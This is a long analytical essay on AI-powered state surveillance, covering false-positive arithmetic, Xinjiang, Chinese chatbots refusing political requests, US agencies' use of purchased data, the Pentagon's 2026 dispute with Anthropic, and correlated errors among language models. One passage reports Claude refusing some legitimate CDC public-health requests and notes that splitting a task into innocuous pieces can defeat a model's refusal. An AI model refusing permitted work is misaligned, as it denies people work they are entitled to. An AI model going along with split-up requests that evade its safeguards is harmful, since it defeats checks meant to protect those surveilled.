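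Surveillance cannot detect an opinion that nobody has expressed. If a million people privately despise the government but post only praise, their posts look the same as those of a million supporters. A model might predict their opinions from what they buy, read or avoid, but its operators cannot check the predictions without knowing who the real opponents are. The same lack of ground truth made it impossible to measure how many terrorists a profile missed. Surveillance therefore works much better against people who are organizing, because they have to communicate, than against people who are waiting for someone else to act first.

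Officials also distort the data. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in Foreign Affairs that officials manipulate numbers that affect their careers, and that machine learning cannot solve this political problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) restates their argument. In Xinjiang, the app scored officials on their work, and nearly everyone flagged ended up on the list for detention or monitoring. If engineers trained a model on those outcomes, it would classify people who use too much electricity as almost always dangerous, and its next list would seem to confirm the rulers' own assumptions.

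This could lead a government to waste money, punish loyal people and miss real discontent. But a regime willing to repress too many people can survive bad information. The authorities in Xinjiang seem to have accepted any number of wrongful detentions in order to miss nobody. Rulers are in more danger when false data hide a problem that repression cannot solve, such as a failing economy or a disloyal army.

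### When repression creates opponents, and when insiders turn

Wrongful arrests can also turn obedient people into active opponents. Suppose each wrongful detention does this to one of the victim's relatives or friends. In the city of 100,000, the precise test would catch 250 organizers but create about 500 new opponents, so the police would lose ground despite making far fewer mistakes than with random arrests. To come out ahead at that rate of backlash, they would need a precision above 50%. If only one wrongful detention in ten had this effect, there would be about 50 new opponents, and the police would be well ahead. The rate of backlash therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the test, and nobody has measured it well.

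Some evidence suggests that surveillance makes people angry as well as afraid. *Knowing Is Disturbing* reports a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China. People who learned how the government controls digital life became significantly less supportive of it. Surveillance had more effect than censorship, and people reacted most strongly when they felt personally targeted. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can help citizens coordinate their dissent, because it provides information about how much the status quo is worth. But people who express disapproval in a survey are not necessarily close to revolt, and fear can keep them from acting on it for decades.

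The people around a dictator may be a greater threat than the public. Xu's theory deals only with citizens who are excluded from power, and Beraja and colleagues counted unrest in the streets, so neither study measured the risk that generals, ministers or party leaders turn against the dictator. A dictator can spy on them too, and a language model that reads every minister's messages might catch a plot that a human officer would have joined. But whoever runs that system knows everyone's secrets and can decide what the dictator sees, and is therefore well placed to lead a coup.

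### Language models as censors, and technology for export

There is more public evidence of AI in Chinese censorship than of language models in Chinese policing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, three of China's largest platforms, use AI to scan text, pictures and video in real time. This lets the platforms block a post before it spreads, whereas censors used to delete it afterward.

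Chatbots allow a new form of control because they can refuse to help someone write a post in the first place. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download and run. They gave the models political requests that were identical except for the place, which was China, a foreign country or an invented one. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request was about China. They also reacted more strongly to requests for help organizing people than to criticism, even when the aim was a peaceful pro-government demonstration.

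Earlier researchers found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who tolerated much complaint but removed posts that could bring people together. The pattern also fits the idea that disrupting organizing early is one of the main ways to entrench a regime. Only the user knows that a chatbot refused to help, while others may be able to find traces of a deleted post.

The control was far from complete. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick, and the models refused some harmless criticism even though they could distinguish it from organizing. Liu and colleagues cannot tell how much of the behavior results from Chinese regulation, since models from different countries also differ in their training data and design. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the China scholar Rory Truex mentions optimists who think AI may undermine dictatorships because it is hard to censor,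 and the models' weak defenses give this view some support.

These restrictions may also affect people who use the models outside China. Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity about China in open-weight models, which people can run abroad without the developer's involvement. If developers built the restrictions into a model, every copy has them.

Chinese companies also export surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found that a facial recognition company became about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a police contract in a place with recent unrest. The contracts also led the companies to develop more software for ordinary businesses, so repression at home helped them compete elsewhere. Exports were still uncommon, with 176 deals among 7,837 companies.

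It is less clear how buyers use the technology. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of the telecommunications company Huawei, points out that there was virtually no quantitative evidence on whether China is exporting "digital authoritarianism", as many governments, think tanks and journalists believe. Governments can use the same cameras to find thieves or protesters, so researchers can learn little about repression from counting sales unless they also compare what each government did before and after it bought the technology.

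### Whether such rule could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the possibility of permanent dictatorship well before modern AI, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that succession had been a major weakness of totalitarian regimes, since Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed the systems they inherited. He thought new technology might help future leaders prevent this, for example by extending their own lives or selecting loyal followers. Later writers give AI a larger role because it might also do the work of the officials, police and soldiers that every dictator has had to rely on.

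Saying that a regime will last forever is a much stronger claim than saying it is entrenched. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it must keep the annual risk below 0.07%.

Controlling the public cannot make a regime permanent while other dangers remain. As an invented example, suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, half from popular revolt and half from splits among the elite. If AI reduced the risk of revolt by a quarter, the total risk would fall to 1.75%, and the regime's expected lifetime would rise from 50 years to 57. Even if AI made revolt impossible, the expected lifetime would rise only to 100 years. If facial recognition reduces local unrest, the risk of revolution may not fall by the same proportion.

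The case for permanence therefore depends on machines that could replace nearly everyone whose refusal can now bring a dictator down, and no police force yet has such machines. A ruler with obedient machines would not need thousands of people to be willing to shoot, as East Germany's leaders did, so past dictatorships would be a poor guide to how long such a regime might last. The regime would still need a way to pass control of the machines from one ruler to the next. Everyone close to the ruler would know that whoever gained that control could take everything, which would give them a stronger reason to plot than any earlier dictator's courtiers had.

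## The United States in 2025 and 2026: purchased data and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Police in Xinjiang set up sensors to record nearby phones. American agencies can usually buy similar data without a warrant from companies that collect it for advertising. In early 2026, such purchases became an issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who decides what surveillance the government may conduct with AI.

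### Buying data instead of demanding it

Many phone apps record where their users are. An app's owner can sell these records. Advertising exchanges also send them, along with an ID number for the phone, to companies bidding to show the user an ad. Data brokers combine records from many apps and sell them to whoever pays, including the government.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling covers data an agency demands, but not data anyone can buy. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls hiring surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". Agencies buy more than location data. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA's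 director said the agency bought records of Americans' internet connections. The records can show which sites a person visits, but not what they write there.

Agencies that buy data without a judge's approval may also break their own rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of its agencies, including ICE, had used purchased phone locations without following privacy rules. One employee had used the data to track coworkers.

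Purchased location records don't include names, but they usually show a phone at its owner's address overnight. Property records can supply the name, and a shopping account can link the name to an email address and then to a social media profile. An analyst could always do this for one suspect, but a language model can do it for thousands of people, at a few dollars each if the costs resemble those in the experiments on anonymous forum users. It can also read each person's posts and summarize their opinions.

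Joining records also combines their errors. If each profile depends on four links, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, only about 81% of profiles will have all four links right (0.95⁴). The other 19% will contain information about someone else, such as a roommate's movements or the posts of a person with the same name.

Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a hypothetical future in which federal agents use purchased data to name the people behind anonymous protest accounts, while AI agents posing as local residents join the organizers' chat groups. Ball argues that all the necessary technology is already in use. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans. The best-documented cases so far involve foreigners living in the United States.

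### Foreign students and people facing deportation

In 2025 the State Department began a program called "catch and revoke", which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas and other terrorist groups. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026) says that the program uses technology similar to that of the contractors Palantir and Babel Street, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio extended the social media checks to visa applicants. Epstein works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group campaigning against such surveillance.

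By August 2025 the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. It said most were revoked for crimes or overstays, and 200 to 300 for alleged support for terrorism. It did not say how many of those students the AI had found, or how many people the AI had flagged by mistake.

Testimony at a trial in Boston in July 2025 showed how officials had chosen some of their targets. Government analysts had checked more than 5,000 people, most of whose names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel, and had written reports on between 100 and 200 of them. Officers held one arrested student, Rümeysa Öztürk of Tufts University, for more than six weeks. She had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. In September the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian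 speech. The website's operators and human analysts did most of the selecting in these cases. The government did not need AI to punish people for their opinions, though AI could make such a search much larger.

A separate check of foreign students produced clearer errors. ICE told a federal court in April 2025 that it had compared 1.3 million students with an FBI crime database and found about 6,400 matches. It then terminated thousands of students' immigration records. Many had only a dismissed charge or a minor traffic offense. The software may have identified them correctly, but a database entry was poor evidence that someone should leave the country. After judges ruled against the government in dozens of cases, it restored the records.

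ICE also uses a Palantir app called ELITE. According to Epstein, who cites the news site 404 Media, the app shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Suppose a score of 80 means an 80% chance that the person lives there. If officers visit 100 such addresses, about 20 will be the wrong home, even though the scores are accurate. If they then use ICE's face-scanning app on whoever answers the door, they add that app's errors. The score also doesn't measure whether ICE has legal grounds to deport the person.

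### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of how their relationship with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

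In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (the administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept two.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. As Judge Lin observed, using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

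Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close".

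### Who should set the limits

Trump and Hegseth argued that the elected commander-in-chief, not technology executives, should decide how the military operates. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it objected to a vendor having a veto.

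Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical case for the government. He argues that a company may turn down the Pentagon's business, but if it supplies a critical tool and keeps control over its lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure the tool will be available. As an example, Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, he had reason to worry, even though Anthropic was offering flexibility.

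Anthropic argued that the law has not caught up with AI. As an example, Amodei said in his public refusal that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei was right that a promise to obey the law does not rule out this kind of surveillance, since buying the data is widely treated as legal. The Pentagon's assurance about its intentions is therefore less useful, because a later secretary could have different ones. But this does not mean a company should write the missing rule, since voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, and those executives could relax their limits whenever they liked. Congress could fix the problem properly by requiring a warrant for purchased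 data. Until it does, a vendor that refuses to allow this use is at least not imposing its rule on anyone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation on March 26, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the other court. That court, the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

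The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate it |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Reason the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |

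Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's entire written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic was being "increasingly hostile" in the press and warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government had also kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, then the company's newest model.

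The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that Anthropic's control over future versions of Claude was enough for the 2018 law to apply. The Pentagon would need newer models, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. Good motives made no difference, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage and did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract.

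The different wording of the two laws explains much of the conflict, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law. The judges also disagreed about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he explicitly threatened the designation over the contract term. But the refused term explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using it in its accounts department. That ban and the insults in the announcement look much more like punishment.

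On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so at the start of December the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although Judge Lin had struck down the other designation and the wider ban.

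### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract refers to existing surveillance laws, and OpenAI said it would also keep control of its technical safeguards. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

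After public criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", meaning mainly citizens and permanent residents. The ban explicitly covers tracking them with purchased data. Its wording is more specific than Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance", and it covers surveillance on any scale. But it applies only to deliberate surveillance and is tied to "applicable laws". An agency that searched a purchased database for foreign spies could expose millions of Americans' movements and say it had not intended to monitor them. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the two sides would settle such a case.

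Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" without seeking similar exceptions. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised its concerns.

### What a refusal can stop

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. The company could not see what officials asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them. Those limits could therefore prevent surveillance only if officials obeyed them, or if someone inside the government noticed a violation and reported it.

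Training a model to refuse would be more direct. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for public health work, and Anthropic then helped the agency get a suitable version. A refusal built into a model can therefore stop a government user, including one doing legitimate work. Splitting up the task can also defeat a refusal, as it can when the task is identifying anonymous writers, because a request to match two lists of addresses looks the same whether the lists contain voters or suspected spies.

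Even a perfectly enforced refusal affects only one supplier. If five companies have good enough models and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. The real chance may be lower, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusing riskier. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the choice "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about openly stated license terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

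An agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no vendor can impose new conditions. The results would probably be somewhat worse, but joining purchased records does not require the best model available, and the models used to unmask forum users in February are already out of date.

A refusal has more force when the product is hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening the company, and according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA had begun using Mythos in April, weeks after the president's ban. The refusal also drew public attention to purchased data and probably helped bring about OpenAI's stricter wording. But these effects depend on a company having a better model than its rivals and being willing to risk a lot of money. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions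 or even billions of dollars. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, so a court victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to accept its terms.

The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" also leaves out many of the people most exposed to surveillance. Foreign students are not Americans, and the State Department and ICE, which monitor them, are not part of the Pentagon. The phrase does not clearly cover an agency that investigates its critics one at a time, even if AI lets it investigate thousands. It does not settle what happens when an agency collects data to find foreigners and later searches it for an American.

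## When better AI reduces false accusations and when it adds to them

A more capable model often makes fewer mistakes per person, and an agency can cite that accuracy as a reason to use it. But whether the agency accuses fewer innocent people also depends on what it is looking for, what evidence it has and how many people it searches.

### The cases compared

| Case | Target | Base rate | Ground truth | Flags that were wrong | Checking one flag |
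|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tips to the FBI | People with terrorist ties | Unknown | FBI investigations | 98.8% contributed nothing significant | An FBI inquiry |
| SKYNET | Al-Qaeda couriers | Perhaps 1 in 550,000 | Seven known phones | 90% to 99.95%, depending on assumptions | An analyst's investigation |
| Lavender | Militants in Gaza | Perhaps 1 in 58 | The army's own sample, loosely defined | 10% | Reportedly about 20 seconds |
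| German air passengers, 2018–19 | Wanted people | 1 in 4,300 | Identity records | 99.7% | A comparison of records |
| London faces, 2026 | People on a watch list | 1 in 1,600 | Identity documents | 0.6% | A stop in the street |
| New abuse pictures | Illegal pictures | About 1 in 370,000 | A reviewer's judgment | About 99.7% at the advertised error rate | Seconds, but a stranger sees a private picture |
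| School monitoring in Kansas | Students in danger or dangerous | Unknown, fairly common | Staff judgment | Almost two thirds | A talk with the student |
| Hacker News users | The person behind an account | Every account had a match | A profile the user had linked | 10% of names | Other evidence about the person |
| Xinjiang | People the state distrusts | Set by the state | None independent of the state | Officers cleared under 2% | A visit by officers afraid to be lenient |

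Some of the low figures in the fifth column are better evidence of accuracy than others. In London, a passport can show whether the camera identified the right person. In Xinjiang, the authorities who made the list also decided who on it was guilty, so the low figure there doesn't show that the list was accurate.

Systems that look for a known person work well when they have distinctive data, and their mistakes are easy to correct because someone can look up who a person is. Mistakes about what a person is planning are harder to correct because no document shows it. An investigator has to watch the person or read their messages, which takes longer, intrudes more and may still not settle the matter.

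Better software would therefore help far more in some of these cases than in others. It could not fill in the birth dates missing from Germany's airline bookings, or detect a plot from calling records that contain no sign of it.

### Checking the same people again

An agency can overcome a low base rate by checking the people it has flagged a second time. The 99% test in the earlier example flagged 990 terrorists and about a million innocent people. Suppose that each further check catches 90% of the terrorists it is given and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people:

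| After | Terrorists still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Third check | 802 | 100 | 89% |

Each extra check multiplies by 90 the odds that a flagged person is a terrorist, but with these checks the agency misses 198 of the 1,000 terrorists instead of 10.

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, accused critics of assuming a single test with serious consequences for everyone it flagged. Taipale argued that real detection systems work in stages and collect more data only on the people still flagged after each stage.

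In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) used a simulation to show how a second stage can help. They created a population of 1,000 groups of five people, made 2% of the groups terrorist cells, and gave everyone an imperfect suspicion score. The second stage averaged each person's score with the scores of their contacts. An innocent person who scored high by chance usually had contacts with low scores, so the average was more accurate at every threshold. In another version, the system collected contact records only around the highest-scoring 2%, and needed complete records on about 10% of the population.

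The simulation made the task easier by assuming that one person in 50 was a terrorist. Jensen and colleagues put the real share in the United States below 1 in 10,000. They also warned that the method offers almost no improvement against people who act alone, and that it can fail if the first stage makes the same mistake about a whole group. For example, if the first stage wrongly gives high scores to everyone who attends a particular mosque, the members' scores will seem to confirm one another.

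The same problem can invalidate the calculation in the table, which assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Suppose half of the million innocent people have something in their records that makes the second check wrongly flag them too. About 505,000 innocent people then stay on the list, and precision is only about 0.2%. The main effect of a third check with the same weakness would be to drop more terrorists from the list.

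Much smaller overlaps also matter. If every check fails to clear the same one in a thousand of the wrongly flagged people, about 1,100 innocent people remain after the third check, and precision is 42% instead of 89%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

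Newer models still tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In open-ended mathematics, all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of questions, while a statistical model that already allowed for some correlation between their failures predicted 2.3%.

Adding more models to a panel therefore helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. (People also disagreed about some of the sentences, but Kohli found that shared difficulty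 explained little of the gap.)

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best of them was right 90.5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

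both wrong = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes (zero if the mistakes are independent). Across the 15 models tested, the correlation between text answers averaged about 0.25.

If two surveillance models each wrongly flag 1% of innocent people and their mistakes are independent, both will flag 0.01% of innocent people. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, both will flag 0.26%. The second model then also flags about 257,000 of the million innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 10,000, and 0.3% of the people both models flag are correctly flagged. The correlation could be higher or lower for rare mistakes about real people, but nobody outside the agencies has been able to test this.

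One remedy for shared mistakes is to use models from different companies. In one version of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both models were wrong. The models erred so often that their individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation. At error rates of 1%, nearly all the shared mistakes come from the correlation, so mixing models should help more. But with a correlation of 0.26, more than a quarter of the innocent people on the list would remain on it.

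New evidence reduces false accusations more than running a second model on the same file, which adds no new facts about the suspect. MI5, for example, narrowed 27,000 candidates to one by comparing them with another known fact about its suspect at each step.

### More data, more coincidences

Collecting more data does not always help either, because it creates more coincidences. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as whether they were near the scene of a crime. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

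The system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes. An innocent person matches five on average and has a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15, so in a city of a million innocent people the system flags about 226. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is far smaller, about 3 in 10³⁵.

If the agency doubles the data to 2,000 attributes and keeps the threshold at 15, the same calculation gives about 83,000 false flags. Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale, neither a new threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure.

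That claim goes too far, even on the paper's own assumptions. If the agency also doubles the threshold, to 30 matches, it wrongly flags only about one person in four million. The population in the formula is the largest the system can handle, so the monitored population does not have to grow impossibly fast for this to work, contrary to Pollanen's objection. A more serious problem is that real targets may not reach 30 matches. The paper gives only a simple formula for how many targets a higher threshold would miss, and it does not test its predictions on data from working surveillance systems.

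The imagined system also treats all matches alike, unlike one that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose terrorists match each attribute twice as often as innocent people. Fifteen matches multiply the odds that a person is a terrorist by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, but the 985 attributes that did not match divide them by roughly 150, giving a combined likelihood ratio of about 220. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the person has only about a 1 in 450 chance of being a terrorist, and the system should not flag them. Two independent facts that are each a thousand times as common among terrorists would be far stronger evidence, raising the odds to ten to one that the person is a terrorist.

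Weighing evidence works only if the system accounts for matches that share a cause. Someone whose commute passes a street where drugs are sold will match that street every weekday, and counting each day separately treats one fact as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. Pollanen roughly estimates that 10,000 locations in a city may amount to only 64 independent ones.

Unequal surveillance also remains a problem. In another of the paper's examples, two neighborhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, but people in the second are four times as likely to match any given attribute. With 100 attributes and a threshold of three matches, the system flags about 1,400 people in the first neighborhood and 32,300 in the second. A careful system could treat a match from the second neighborhood as weaker evidence, but its operator would have to know how much more closely the police watch that neighborhood.

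### Too few terrorists to learn from

To weigh evidence, a system needs an estimate of how much more common each fact is among terrorists than among other people. Jonas and Harper argued in 2006 that there were too few cases to learn this from. They pointed out that retailers have data on millions of customers and still get a response from only a few percent of the people they target. A wasted mailing costs the retailer about a dollar, while a wasted terrorism investigation costs far more and targets an innocent person.

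They also rejected the idea of investigating whatever looks unusual. Everyone is unusual in some way, and terrorists can try to act normally, so such a search could do worse than picking people at random.

Taipale replied that a model can learn from the instructions that terrorists publish for one another and from crimes that often precede an attack, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and suspicious money transfers. These sources provide more examples, but a model trained on identity theft will mostly find identity thieves, most of whom are not terrorists.

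A model that reads content is less limited by the shortage of examples, because it has learned from ordinary text what threats, explosives and recruitment look like. Like a detective, it can recognize a written plan without having seen hundreds of earlier ones. For example, Najibullah Zazi's question about mixing explosives would have been alarming even if nobody had ever attacked a subway.

Such a model also blurs the distinction between following a suspect and searching for a pattern. Jonas and Harper give an example of useful analysis that combines three facts: an informant says someone visited Afghanistan in June 2001, business records show that this person later learned to scuba dive, and al-Qaeda plans to have divers mine cruise ships. A language model could look for combinations like this in everyone's records, applying to the whole population the kind of reasoning that Jonas and Harper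 recommended for suspects.

Their argument still applies to plots that leave no revealing text. It also applies to measuring the results, because nobody knows how many people who write alarming messages are planning an attack and how many are boasting, joking or writing a novel.

### Evidence that a model invents or overreads

Language models sometimes report things that are not in a document, or mistake a joke for a plan. Even rare mistakes add up over a long file. Suppose a model misreads one innocent document in a thousand as incriminating, and reads 200 documents about each person. About 18% of innocent people (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) will then have at least one document wrongly marked as incriminating. Among 100 million innocent adults, that could give investigators a reason to suspect about 18 million.

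A reviewer can catch an invented message by looking for it in the file, but it is harder to catch an AI reading too much into a real message, because the words are there. An AI agent that keeps searching until it finds something suspicious collects coincidences, much as Pollanen's imagined system does, even if its final report contains only the three most convincing.

### Reviewers who accept the machine's answer

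People are supposed to catch these mistakes, but in experiments they often defer to the machine. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and gave them the answer of an AI that was right about 93% of the time. People did better with this help, but they often accepted the AI's wrong answers. On average, people with the AI did no better than the AI alone, though some individuals did. Adding a similarity score made them more certain but did not help them reject the errors.

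Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the AI's answers influenced people who had been told to ignore them. After a round in which the AI was always right, participants relied on it more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. London officers, whose alerts are right more than 99% of the time, could easily come to rely on them in the same way.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that participants often missed the facial recognition software's errors, even on pairs of faces that people usually judge correctly. Participants also overruled many of the software's correct answers.

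This makes a human check much weaker than it looks. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct flags and 80% of wrong ones. The reviewer's approval then multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by only 1.2, compared with 90 for each independent check in the terrorist example.

A persuasive explanation can lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their final decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

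Agencies are likely to send human reviewers the cases that are hardest for a model, where its advice is also least reliable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's output directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations can help when they make an answer easy to verify. A quotation that a reviewer can find in the original conversation is therefore more useful than a fluent paragraph about someone's state of mind. Reviewers also rely less on the AI if they must decide before seeing its answer, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people prefer systems that do not require this.

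These experiments may overstate the problem for trained officers who have to answer for a wrongful arrest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that how much people over-rely on automated advice seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable they are. But accountability helps only if reviewers are held responsible for accusing innocent people as well as for missing guilty ones.

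Deference to AI matches has already harmed people outside the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Customers were confronted and banned because of bad matches, and in one incident an 11-year-old girl was searched. Regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

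### Missing truth and changing targets

If reviewers approve nearly everything, an agency's records will make its model look nearly always right. Outsiders can rarely correct that impression. Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult to know which government programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked. False accusations usually become public only when someone disproves them. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, but these could be most of the wrongful arrests that occurred or a small fraction.

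Agreement between two models does not prove that they are right, because both can make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that detects some of these shared mistakes without known answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that a message is a threat and that it is not. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. With text answers, the test detected between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes. It missed the cases in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because the test cannot distinguish these from correct answers.

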